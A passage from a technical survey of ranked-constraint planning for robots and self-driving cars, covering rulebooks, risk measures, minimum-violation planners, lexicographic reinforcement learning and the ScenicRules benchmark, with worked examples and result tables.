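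TierCEM needs no weights, but it still needs tuning. In a smaller test with five runs per setting, reducing the initial spread of the samples from 1.0 to 0.75 cut the number of successful runs from five to two under one order and from five to none under the other.

In a harder task, a simulated robot pushes a block to a goal past a similar disk and lane. The table compares TierCEM, which here ranks progress first, to a planner that treats all constraints alike and puts them before the task. Violations are given as the share of time steps, averaged over 20 runs. In the lower half of the table, planning relies on a learned world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see after each action, and on small networks that estimate the margins from those predictions.

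| Method | Model | Final distance from goal (pixels) | Disk violated | Lane violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM, disk above lane | Exact | 20.6 | 0.5% | 64.8% |
| TierCEM, lane above disk | Exact | 22.3 | 44.0% | 10.3% |
| Constraints before task | Exact | 21.3 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TierCEM, disk above lane | Learned | 58.0 | 10.4% | 66.4% |
| TierCEM, lane above disk | Learned | 45.3 | 54.3% | 3.2% |
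| Constraints before task | Learned | 105.1 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

With exact predictions, the order decided which constraint the robot broke, but the robot didn't have to break either. The planner without ranks got just as close to the goal and almost entirely satisfied both constraints. A true lexicographic optimum would have done the same, so TierCEM broke its lower-ranked constraint unnecessarily. One likely reason is that every short plan had to make progress, which rules out slower detours. The ranks did help when Roldan Sanchez and colleagues moved the goal farther away. TierCEM then finished 31 pixels from the goal, while the planner without ranks finished 88 pixels away.

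With the learned model, the order still determined which constraint the planner sacrificed, but the robot entered the disk on 10.4% of steps even when the disk ranked above the lane. It also stopped farther from the goal, although progress had the highest rank. The progress constraint requires only that a plan end nearer the goal than it started, so it does not reward moving faster. Two weighted planners finished within 15 pixels of the goal and entered the disk less often than TierCEM did with the lane ranked above the disk, but they left the lane on more than a quarter of steps, compared with 3.2% for TierCEM.

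### Wrong margins and wrong predictions

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested two kinds of error separately in a simpler task, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a disk and staying inside a boundary. With exact margins, the robot reached the goal safely. When they added random errors to the margins, or used a network trained on only half of the area, it stayed safe but never reached the goal. The planner's scoring may explain part of this caution, because it gives each plan the margin of its worst step, and the lowest of eight noisy readings tends to be too low. With independent errors of the size they used, a plan that keeps a constant distance from the disk, which has a radius of 1.4, would appear about 0.5 closer than it is.

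Errors in predicted motion had the opposite effect. When the planner's model had the robot's speed wrong by 80%, the robot reached the goal but violated constraints in three of five runs. The planner computed exact margins, but for a path that the robot didn't follow.

Jia and How encountered a similar error on the robot arm. Adding up the policy's commands predicted a movement of 315 millimetres, but the arm typically moved 98. Rescaling the predictions to match recorded movements cut the typical error at the end of the path to 19 millimetres. They also widened the safety margins to cover most of the remaining error.

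## Rulebooks: ranking the rules of driving

A small robot may get by with two or three ranked constraints, but a car has to follow traffic law, local custom and its passengers' wishes, which often conflict. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a highway with a limit of 65 miles per hour where most people drive at 80. Driving at either speed can raise the risk of an accident. The law doesn't settle such cases, because most traffic laws are imprecise and some contradict each other, relying on human drivers' judgement (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021, *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*).

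A car that treated every rule as binding would sometimes find no permitted trajectory and stop in the middle of traffic. Dividing the rules into hard and soft doesn't solve this. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, Wongpiromsarn describes a pedestrian who steps out so late that the car must either brake and perhaps hit them or swerve and perhaps hit an oncoming car. If neither option satisfies the hard constraint against harm, the car must still act even though the problem has no solution.

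Rulebooks rank the rules of driving. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed them at the company nuTonomy to specify the behaviour of self-driving cars. Their method has no infeasible problems, because the car takes the least bad outcome when every possible outcome is bad. Singapore's Technical Reference 68, a standards document for automated vehicles, also recommends a hierarchy of rules for cases where rules conflict.

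### Scoring a violation

A rule is a function r that gives every trajectory x a violation score r(x) of zero or more. Zero means the trajectory complies, and a higher score means a worse violation. A trajectory here includes the movements of all road users, because a collision depends on other road users as well as the car.

A rule's score must distinguish small violations from large ones, because the car can't always comply. If the speed limit is 45 km/h and any speeding scores 1, a car that has briefly reached 46 has no reason not to do 90. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. The two scores can rank violations differently. Ten seconds at up to 50 km/h is worse than four seconds at up to 60 if only time counts, but multiplying by the largest excess gives scores of 50 and 60, which makes the shorter violation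 worse. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

A trajectory can also break the same rule several times. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) therefore builds the score in three stages. It scores the violation at each moment with respect to one road user, combines these scores over the whole trajectory, and then combines the results for all road users. Each combination can be a maximum or a sum, and the choice can change which trajectory scores worse. For example, suppose one car passes ten parked cars 10 cm too close to each, and another passes nine at the proper distance and one 50 cm too close. The second car is worse by the maximum (50 against 10), but the first is worse by the sum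 (100 against 50).

### How ranked rules order trajectories

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority relation between them. Of any two rules, one may rank above the other, both may rank equally, or the designer may leave them unranked relative to each other. The relation is a preorder, so it must be transitive.

The rulebook then orders the trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r with

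r(x) > r(y),

there is a rule r′ of strictly higher priority than r with

r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse, it does better on a more important rule. If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. Censi and colleagues prove that this relation between trajectories is also transitive, so preferences never form a cycle, and that two trajectories are equally good only if they have the same score on every rule.

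If the rules form a single ranked list, the rulebook orders trajectories lexicographically, in the strict sense. Exact ties are rare between estimated risks but common between violation scores, because every trajectory that complies with a rule scores exactly zero on it. A clearance rule that requires a gap of at least one metre scores gaps of 1.1 and 3 metres the same, so it works like an objective with a threshold.

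### A car parked in the lane

Censi and colleagues illustrate rulebooks with an obstacle in the car's lane. In a simplified version, the obstacle is a parked car and there is no oncoming traffic. The car can stop behind the parked car, cross the lane line by 1 m to pass it, or stay in the lane and pass it with a gap of 0.3 m. The clearance rule requires a gap of 1 m, and the progress rule counts the metres of the route that the car fails to drive.

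| Trajectory | Collision | Clearance (m short) | Lane keeping (m over the line) | Progress (m not driven) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the parked car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Cross the line by 1 m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past at 0.3 m | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

If the rules are ranked in column order, the car stops, because stopping is the only trajectory that complies with the first three rules. It waits until somebody moves the parked car, possibly forever. The delivery robot stays in its loading bay for the same reason. If progress ranks above lane keeping, and clearance still ranks above both, the car crosses the line.

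Each trajectory breaks exactly one rule, so the car always breaks the rule ranked last, and it squeezes past only if that rule is clearance. The planner on nuTonomy's research car behaved the same way. With lane keeping ranked above clearance, it planned a path inside the lane, close to a stationary vehicle, and with the order reversed, the path crossed the lane boundary.

The scores also determine how far the car departs from a rule. If the car can choose any path and clearance ranks first, it crosses the line by 0.7 m, which is just enough to give the required gap. Crossing further would worsen the lane violation without improving the clearance score.

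The right order of rules can still give a bad result if a rule's score leaves out something important. A car waiting at a red light blocks the route just as a parked car does. Because the rulebook in the table ranks progress above lane keeping, it would send the autonomous car around the queue. The designer could prevent this by having the progress rule ignore vehicles that are waiting in traffic.

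### Refining a rulebook and leaving pairs unranked

A designer doesn't have to settle every priority at once. Censi and colleagues define three ways to develop an existing rulebook:

- Priority refinement ranks two rules that were previously unranked.
- Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, with a combined score that rises whenever any of the separate scores rises. A weighted sum with positive weights qualifies.
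- Augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

They prove that each operation preserves every strict preference of the original rulebook and can only add new ones. Inserting a rule higher up can reverse a preference. For example, if someone added a top-ranked rule against crossing solid lines to the rulebook that makes the car cross the line, the car would stop again.

This lets several authors work on one rulebook. A country can add its own rules to an international base, and a manufacturer can then complete the rulebook. In the university's article, the mathematician Konstantin Slutsky imagines a law that puts avoiding harm to people and property first but doesn't rank staying in lane against staying away from the kerb. Each manufacturer could then rank those two as it liked, provided both stayed below avoiding harm.

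Leaving two rules unranked allows more optimal behaviors than ranking them in either order. Suppose that in the parked-car example progress ranks above clearance and lane keeping, which are unranked relative to each other. Driving past is then better than stopping, but any crossing from 0 to 0.7 m is optimal, because moving further out improves one score and worsens the other. Ranking the two rules leaves only 0 m if lane keeping comes first, or 0.7 m if clearance does. A designer who wants a crossing in between can give the rules equal rank and merge them by adding the squares of their scores. The best crossing is then 0.35 m, which leaves a gap of 0.65 m.

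A rulebook gives no guidance on choices between rules it leaves unranked. Two manufacturers' cars may therefore behave differently in the same street, and an inspector can't fault either of them. Xiao and colleagues allow no unranked pairs in their version, which suits their method of relaxing rules, starting with the lowest priority, when the car can't keep them all. Wongpiromsarn (2026) explains in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that any rulebook can be refined into a single ranked list for a planner that needs one, and that whatever is optimal under the list is also optimal under the original rulebook.

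### A small chance of hitting a pedestrian

A rulebook in this form compares outcomes, but a car has to choose before it knows the outcome. Collin and colleagues want an outside observer to be able to score a drive from what happened, without knowing what the car believed. This suits an investigation after a crash. But to plan, the car needs to compare a likely minor violation with an unlikely serious one, and the order of the rules alone isn't enough for that.

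Wongpiromsarn's solution is to give each rule a risk measure ρ and a threshold τ. The risk measure turns the range of possible violation scores into one number, such as their average or their worst case. A planned trajectory's score on the rule is then

max(ρ − τ, 0)

and the order of the rules applies as before.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them may step into the road, and some are more likely to do so if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way. The score for a collision is the square of the car's speed on impact.

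| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if so | Average score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move over by 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and lane keeping second. Passenger comfort and helping the flow of traffic rank below both, and neither ranks above the other. Gentle braking makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, so its average score is almost eight times that of keeping the same speed.

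Each of the four trajectories is best under some setting. If the average collision score has a threshold of zero, the car brakes hard to a stop, because moving over breaks the lane rule. If the lane rule allows a deviation of 1 m, the car moves over instead. If a 0.1% chance of collision is acceptable, it keeps the same speed. If the worst case must stay below 200 and the lane rule allows no deviation, it slows down gently. The rules are ranked the same way in all four cases, so ranking pedestrian safety first does not determine how the car should drive past pedestrians.

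Averages can also hide rare disasters, so Wongpiromsarn's later paper uses conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, in its highway-merging simulation. The designer must also choose that share, and the choice can reverse the order of two actions. Over the worst 1% of cases, keeping the same speed scores 22.5 and slowing gently scores 175. Over the worst 0.1%, the scores are 225 and 175.

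Suppose the car keeps its speed under the 0.1% limit and hits somebody who steps out. An observer who scores only the outcome will find three other trajectories would have been better. To tell bad luck from a bad decision, an investigator also needs the car's predictions and the thresholds. The ranking helps explain the decision. Wongpiromsarn proves that if an alternative has a lower risk score on some rule than the trajectory chosen as optimal, there must be another rule, not lower in priority, on which the alternative could turn out worse.

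### Fault, custom and circumstance

A rulebook can rank collisions by blame. Censi and colleagues ran their planner on a case in which two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and move slowly towards the car. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs about 13 metres to stop and can't avoid a collision. When one rule covers all collisions, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more time to slow down. When avoiding collisions that are its own fault ranks above avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

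Under the second order, the car avoids blame but collides at a higher speed. This may be sensible as a general policy, since other drivers can rely on a car that stays on its own side. But it ranks avoiding fault above reducing physical harm, and a manufacturer that pays for the collisions it causes has a financial interest in that order. Censi and colleagues argue that rules and priorities on safety and liability should come from national and global regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

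Other priorities depend on local habits, such as the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left ahead of the oncoming traffic as the light turns green. Censi and colleagues suggest using local data to learn details such as the usual distance from obstacles, while the safety rules stay fixed at the top. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. The company estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals.

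The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of rules. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 10³⁵ for 19 rules, so it ranks groups of rules and lets users reorder the groups to suit the situation. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call may put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road. A car with weak brakes should give more priority to the rules about distance.

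Collin and colleagues present a single ranking of the rules for all situations as an advantage. Engineers don't have to write requirements for each scenario, and the car's priorities stay the same in situations that nobody foresaw. A ranking that changes with the situation needs another rule to decide when it changes, and the car can get that decision wrong.

### Comparing rulebooks with human judgements

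In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook against human opinion. They simulated several ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenes and showed the videos in pairs. They asked 65 people with driving experience in North America to choose the more reasonable drive in each pair, and collected 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs. Experts had written the 14-rule rulebook without seeing the data.

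The researchers compared the rulebook with models that learned from the judgements using the same 14 violation scores. These included logistic regression, here a weighted sum of the scores, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because one option had more clearance on the left and the other had more on the right, so a small decision tree decided those.

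| Model | Agreement with the crowd, all pairs | Pairs on which over 90% of people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% |

The median participant agreed with the crowd's overall preference on 84.1% of pairs, so the rulebook came close to human consistency without being trained on the judgements. Over all pairs, it differed from the weighted sum by much less than the variation between test runs. In one pair, both learned models made the serious mistake of choosing to hit a pedestrian rather than a vehicle, while the rulebook and 29 of 34 people chose to hit the vehicle.

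However, the rulebook also disagreed with the crowd on about 13% of the pairs that people found easy, so differences of opinion can't explain all its errors. One such pair shows a problem with strict ranking. In one video, the car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. In the other, it passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook ranks keeping to the correct side above clearance on the right, so it favours the second drive, but all 14 people chose the first. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

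In another pair, the problem was a rule's score. The rulebook favoured a lane change that kept the car further from pedestrians on the pavement, but none of the 14 people agreed. The researchers concluded that the required distance might be too large.

Chang and colleagues tested a different rulebook on the same data and reached 80.9% agreement. Agreement rose to 86% when they chose the best order of the rule groups for each scene, keeping the safety-critical group at the top. They fitted these orders to the same judgements used to score them, so the gain is probably smaller in new scenes. They tried every permitted order, so 86% is also the most that reordering these groups could achieve. The remaining 14% must come from the definitions of the rules, the strictness of the ranking or inconsistent judgements.

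How each rule is defined matters a good deal. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, the preferred drive changed in 69 pairs. In another scene, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving to restore the distance above holding course, but most people preferred holding course because the pedestrians had caused the violation. Counting only violations caused by the car might have matched their choice without changing the order of the rules.

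These judgements cover only scenes with sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, in which other road users did not react to the car. People also saw only completed drives, so we can't tell from their choices how large a chance of hitting a pedestrian they would accept to keep traffic moving.

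## Planning and learning to drive under ranked rules

A rulebook compares proposed trajectories, but a car in traffic also has to find a good one within a fraction of a second. The search can be large because each of N ranked rules may be kept or broken, which gives 2^N combinations, or 256 for eight rules.

### Minimum-violation planning

When no trajectory satisfies every rule, a minimum-violation planner looks for the one that breaks them least, in order of priority. The method developed from planning with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "always stay off the pavement" or "do not enter the junction before stopping". Jana Tumova, Luis Reyes Castro, Emilio Frazzoli and two co-authors published a version for conflicting rules in 2013. Frazzoli later worked on rulebooks.

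Planners of this kind convert each rule into an automaton, a small state machine that records the part of the past the rule depends on. The automaton for the junction rule has two states, "not yet stopped" and "stopped". The planner then searches a graph in which every node combines a position of the car with the states of all the automata. Entering the junction breaks the rule only if the automaton is in "not yet stopped". The augmented states that repair thresholds also add information about the past, but they add a running total, while this automaton adds only whether the car has stopped.

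Each move has a list of penalties, one per rule. Suppose staying off the pavement ranks first, staying in the lane ranks second, and a van blocks the lane. Passing the van on the pavement takes one step and has a total penalty of (1, 0). Passing it in the oncoming lane takes three steps and has a total penalty of (0, 3), which is smaller in lexicographic order. An ordinary shortest-path search can work with these lists because adding the same penalties to two partial routes does not change which is better, so the search can discard the worse of two routes to the same node. This would fail if a rule's score were the worst violation on the route instead of the sum, because a bad step later could make the two routes equal on that rule, and a lower-ranked rule could then favor the discarded route.

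Tumova and co-authors gave each formula a positive weight according to its priority, as Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) explain in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*. On a finite graph, weights can reproduce the strict order. The best route never needs to visit a node twice, so in a graph of 1,000 nodes it has fewer than 1,000 moves. If each move adds at most 1 to the lane count, a weight of 1,000 on the pavement rule is enough to keep the strict order.

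The finite graph is also the method's main limitation. Xiao and colleagues object that this earlier work leaves out vehicle dynamics or reduces them to a finite set of states and moves. Whether a real car can stop behind the van depends on its speed and brakes.

### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

Xiao and colleagues therefore plan with a detailed model of a car. The planner controls jerk, which is the rate of change of acceleration, and the acceleration of the steering, and both have limits. Each rule becomes a barrier constraint. Let b be a number that is zero or more when the car keeps the rule, such as the gap to a parked car minus the required gap. The constraint limits how fast b may fall:

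db/dt ≥ −k · b

With k = 0.5 per second, the car may close the gap at 5 metres per second when it has 10 metres to spare and at 0.5 metres per second when it has 1 metre to spare. With nothing to spare, it must not close the gap at all. If b starts above zero, it stays above zero. Jerk changes the gap only through acceleration and then speed, so the planner uses a higher-order version that applies the same condition repeatedly until the controls appear in it.

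At any instant the car's state is fixed, so the constraints are linear in the controls. A quadratic program finds gentle controls that satisfy all the constraints and keep the car near the middle of its lane. Solving each program usually takes less than 0.01 seconds.

Sometimes no controls satisfy all the constraints, and the planner has to give up some rules. It sorts the rules into priority classes and relaxes them in a fixed sequence. With three classes, numbered from the least important, it tries these sets:

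none, {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}

It stops at the first set that lets the car complete the drive, so class 3 is relaxed only if relaxing both lower classes is not enough. The program still penalizes breaking a relaxed rule, with larger penalties for more important rules.

The sequence protects the higher classes from being broken, but it can let the car break them more than necessary. Suppose class 1 is minimum speed, class 2 is lane keeping, and the car must pass a parked car with a gap that grows with speed. The planner tries relaxing {2} before {1, 2}, so it may find a trajectory that holds the minimum speed but crosses the line by a full metre. Slowing down would have reduced both the required gap and the crossing. The paper's own definition ranks the slower trajectory higher because it has a lower score on lane keeping, the more important rule, but the planner never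 reaches it.

### Passing and failing a drive

The same planner can also check a finished drive. Given a trajectory, it searches for a better one that breaks only rules of the same or lower priority. If it finds one, the original fails. Xiao and colleagues tested this on a hand-drawn trajectory in each of three street scenes, using eight rules. Clearance from pedestrians ranked highest and minimum speed lowest, with lane keeping and comfort just above minimum speed.

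| Scene | Rules broken by the hand-drawn trajectory | Rules broken by the planner's trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car, moving car, one pedestrian | Minimum speed 0.682 | Minimum speed 0.539 |
| Two parked cars, moving car, two pedestrians | Pedestrian clearance 0.01, lane 0.23, clearance from moving cars 0.22 | Lane 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
| Pedestrian getting out of a parked car | Clearance from moving cars 0.01, lane 0.025 | Lane 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

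All three hand-drawn trajectories failed. The third failure is the most questionable. Judging by its speed score, which is roughly the typical shortfall as a share of the minimum speed, the planner's car moved at about a quarter of that minimum. The planner's trajectory also strayed slightly further out of its lane than the hand-drawn one. It ranked higher only because the hand-drawn trajectory came a little too close to a moving vehicle. Xiao and colleagues recognise that the test would fail a trajectory even when the alternative is only very slightly better, and suggest adding a "provisional pass" that triggers a closer look.

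A fail is well supported because the planner has produced a better trajectory. A pass means only that the planner did not find one, and it can miss trajectories that need preparation because it optimises each short interval separately. The planner is also given the future movements of everyone in the scene, so a driver can fail for not having foreseen something.

In the third scene, the planner's first solution was to stop behind the parked car, which broke only the minimum speed rule and fully satisfied the priority order. Xiao and colleagues thought this might not be desirable, so they also relaxed the lane keeping and comfort rules, and the car drove around the parked one. In doing so, they overrode their own ranking, as a designer would by moving progress above lane keeping in the rulebook example.

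### Folding a rule hierarchy into one number

Solving up to 2^N problems is slow. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace them with a single reward that ranks trajectories by which rules they keep. Every rule i has a margin mᵢ, which is negative if the trajectory breaks the rule. With N rules, numbered from the most important, the reward is

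R = Σ a^(N−i+1) · step(mᵢ) + average margin

The function step(m) is 1 if the trajectory keeps the rule and 0 if it does not. The base a must be greater than 2, and every margin must lie between −a/2 and a/2. Veer and colleagues use a = 2.01. With three rules, the powers are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, and there are eight possible ranks:

| Rank | Rules kept | Reward before the average margin |
|---|---|---|
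| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 14.17 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 12.16 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 10.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 8.12 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 6.05 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.04 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.01 |
| 8 | none | 0 |

Keeping rule 1 is worth more than keeping rules 2 and 3 together, because each power of a number above 2 exceeds the sum of the lower powers. The average margin separates trajectories of the same rank without changing the order of the ranks. It lies between −1.005 and 1.005, and neighbouring ranks are at least 2.01 apart. The margin could close that gap only if the higher-ranked trajectory broke every rule by the maximum, but a trajectory that breaks every rule is in rank 8, the lowest.

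Pass/fail rules meet the earlier condition for a sufficient weight. Each rule has only two outcomes, so the smallest gap between them is fixed, and the designer can choose the weights without knowing anything about the road. The condition fails when the degree of violation counts, because two collisions can differ in severity by an arbitrarily small amount, and no fixed weight makes every such difference outweigh the lower rules.

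The formula doesn't rank degrees of violation by priority, because the average gives all margins the same weight. Suppose two trajectories crash but keep the rules on lanes and comfort. The first has margins of −0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and the second −0.1, 0.5 and 0. The first crash is much worse, but its average margin is 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the second, so it gets the higher reward. A designer could split the collision rule into several pass/fail rules, one for each level of severity, and rank them, but each new rule doubles the top weight. With 19 rules, that weight is about 576,000, large enough for 32-bit rounding to hide small differences in the average margin.

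The step function also gives the optimiser no slope to follow. Veer and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^(−cm)), with a large c. At c = 30, the value they use to plot the reward for two rules, a trajectory that breaks rule 1 by a margin of 0.02 still receives 35% of the reward for keeping it, and one that keeps it by 0.02 receives 65%. If the first keeps rules 2 and 3 comfortably and the second breaks both badly, the first scores about 9.6 and the second 4.6, so the priority order is reversed for trajectories this close to the boundary. A larger c narrows the affected zone but flattens the curve everywhere else, leaving the optimiser less slope to follow.

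The planner works in two stages because the reward has many local peaks. It first builds a tree of simple manoeuvres, choosing every two time steps whether to accelerate or brake and whether to steer left, straight or right. Over ten steps this gives 6⁵ = 7,776 trajectories, and a graphics processor scores them all in less than 0.04 seconds. The planner then improves the best one with ten gradient steps, carries out the first action of the result and plans again.

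Veer and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stationary car. The rules, in order of priority, were to avoid collisions, not cross the solid line, not cross the dashed line, end up parallel to the lane, and drive at between 2 and 15 metres per second. When the approaching car was too fast to stop, it crossed the dashed line if the next lane had a gap. If another vehicle blocked that lane, it crossed the solid line and passed on the shoulder. When it was slow enough to stop, it stopped. When the obstacle was a double-parked car that left enough room, it drove past without breaking any rule.

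The planner made all these decisions with the same rules and parameters. Planning took about 0.09 seconds per cycle on the road and at most 0.13 seconds at an intersection with a stop sign. Veer and colleagues did not run a competing planner on the same scenes, so the tests show that the method is fast enough and makes sensible choices, but not that it drives better than a planner with a carefully weighted reward.

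### Learning to drive with ranked objectives

A planner needs a model of the car and the scene at every step. Li and Czarnecki instead trained an agent by trial and error in the traffic simulator SUMO, using their version of thresholded Q-learning with a tolerance around the best action. The agent drove through a junction of a major and a minor road in random traffic. It chose among nine actions, seven for speed and two for changing lane, and had four objectives in this order:

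1. Make only valid lane changes. A hand-written rule removes the others.
2. Stay safe. The reward is −1 for a collision, or when a collision is less than three seconds away and getting closer.
3. Follow traffic rules. The reward is −1 for failing to give way, −0.02 for waiting without need, and up to −1 for being in the wrong lane for a turn.
4. Drive quickly and comfortably. This is another hand-written rule.

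They compared three agents. The first learned from a weighted sum of the rewards, and the second used the ranked objectives. The third also used the ranked objectives, but learned a separate safety value for each of up to 32 surrounding vehicles and used the lowest of them. The table gives the share of 1,000 test episodes with each kind of violation.

| Agent | Collision | Failure to give way | Wrong lane for a turn |
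|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, one safety value per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The third agent needed about 500,000 training steps to reach a good policy, compared with 3 million for the second. On a ring road not used in its training, it collided in 3.5% of episodes. Learning about each vehicle separately therefore reduced collisions by about as large a factor as ranking the objectives did.

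The weighted sum was a weak baseline. Li and Czarnecki tried several sets of weights without much improvement, but they accept that a good set might exist and be hard to find. The ranked agents also had more help than the weighted agent, because hand-written rules covered two of their four objectives. At one point in training the weighted agent seemed to improve, but videos showed that it had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road until all the traffic had gone.

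Only lane-change validity ranks above safety, yet the agent collided in one episode out of 28, which is far too often for a real car. One possible reason is the tolerance on the safety objective, which was 0.2 during training. The penalty for a collision is 1, so if collisions were the only source of penalty, an action with a collision risk 20 percentage points above the safest action's would still pass the filter. Li and Czarnecki adjusted the tolerance by hand before testing. Using the lowest of the per-vehicle values can also understate risk, since two vehicles that each pose a 2% risk together pose nearly 4%.

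In *Autonomous Driving*, a master's thesis on the same agent, Li (2019) shows why no single tolerance is quite right. Suppose an agent can wait with a penalty of 1 per step, finish with a one-time penalty of 10, or finish with no penalty. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever has a total discounted penalty of 10, the same as finishing with the one-time penalty. Yet a tolerance of 2 allows waiting and rules out the one-time penalty.

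Li addresses this by treating the slack δ as a budget. The agent subtracts the expected loss of each decision and divides what is left by γ to get the budget for the next step. With a slack of 1, an agent can take the detour that the per-state tolerance ruled out, which has an expected loss of 0.5 and leaves about 0.505 for the next step. The policy depends on the remaining budget as well as the state, and Li proves that the method finds exactly the policies within the slack. The method needs the transition probabilities, which a car in traffic does not have, so Li also proposes an approximate version that learns without them.

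*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied the same idea in CARLA, a more realistic simulator. It trained a thresholded lexicographic Q-network to drive among pedestrians, with a separate learner for each objective. In 2022, researchers also applied a lexicographic actor–critic method to urban driving.

### Testing driving agents against ranked rules

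Many driving benchmarks, including nuPlan and NAVSIM, combine collisions, progress and comfort into one weighted score. ScenicRules, which Chang and colleagues released in February 2026, scores agents against its 19-rule rulebook instead.

For its 200 common scenarios, Chang and colleagues listed the possible combinations of manoeuvres and positions for two other vehicles, with or without a pedestrian, and picked 100 of each type to cover the range. The set with a pedestrian has 3,232 combinations, and each differs from one of the chosen 100 in at most two of seven attributes. The other 27 scenarios recreate near-accidents from collision reports that companies testing automated vehicles filed in California. A language model turned each report into a short program describing the scene, and people corrected the errors.

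Each program leaves some details open, such as speeds and distances. A search algorithm tries 30 settings per scenario, using the results so far to look for settings in which the agent breaks important rules. A run's score is the total weight of the rules it breaks, divided by the total weight of all the rules. A rule with m lower-priority rules has weight 2^m, the same doubling as in the reward of Veer and colleagues. With four rules weighted 8, 4, 1 and 1, a run that breaks the top rule and one of the bottom rules scores 9/14, or 0.64.

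Chang and colleagues tested two agents. One is a hand-written controller that follows a given path, and the other is a PPO-trained policy that comes with the MetaDrive simulator.

| Scenarios | Agent | Average score (0 is best) | Runs with a broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Hand-written | 0.127 | 76.6% |
| Common, vehicles only | PPO | 0.134 | 96.9% |
| Common, with a pedestrian | Hand-written | 0.124 | 86.4% |
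| Common, with a pedestrian | PPO | 0.161 | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Hand-written | 0.470 | 99.3% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | PPO | 0.252 | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Hand-written | 0.265 | 98.0% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | PPO | 0.105 | 92.7% |

The hand-written controller was slightly better in ordinary traffic and clearly worse in near-accidents. The failure rates are high partly because the search is designed to find failures and because breaking any of the 19 rules, even a minor one, counts as a failure. Both agents are also basic. Chang and colleagues leave more advanced driving systems to future work, so the benchmark does not yet have results for the kind of system used in commercial robotaxis.

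The average score is harder to interpret than a single run's score because the doubling weights preserve the priority order within a run but allow trade-offs between rules across runs. With weights of 8 and 4, an agent that breaks the top rule in 1% of runs has the same average as one that breaks the second rule in 2%, though the second agent would always rank higher under a strict order. A designer who wants the order to hold across runs has to first compare how often each agent breaks the top rule.

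In one scenario, the agent drives straight across a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left. With some settings it failed to give way and collided, while with others it swerved and avoided the collision but left the drivable area. Both outcomes broke three rules, so counting violations would not distinguish them, but the rulebook ranks the collision as worse.

### Sensor range and prediction errors

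Simulated agents usually receive exact positions, but a real car has to estimate them. Xiao and colleagues built a second version of their planner for a car that detects other road users only within 20 metres. A rule about pedestrians becomes active when a pedestrian comes into range. The planner predicts other road users' movements over the next ten seconds from their current motion. If no controls satisfy all the active rules, it relaxes the lowest-priority class, then the next lowest as well, and so on until a solution exists.

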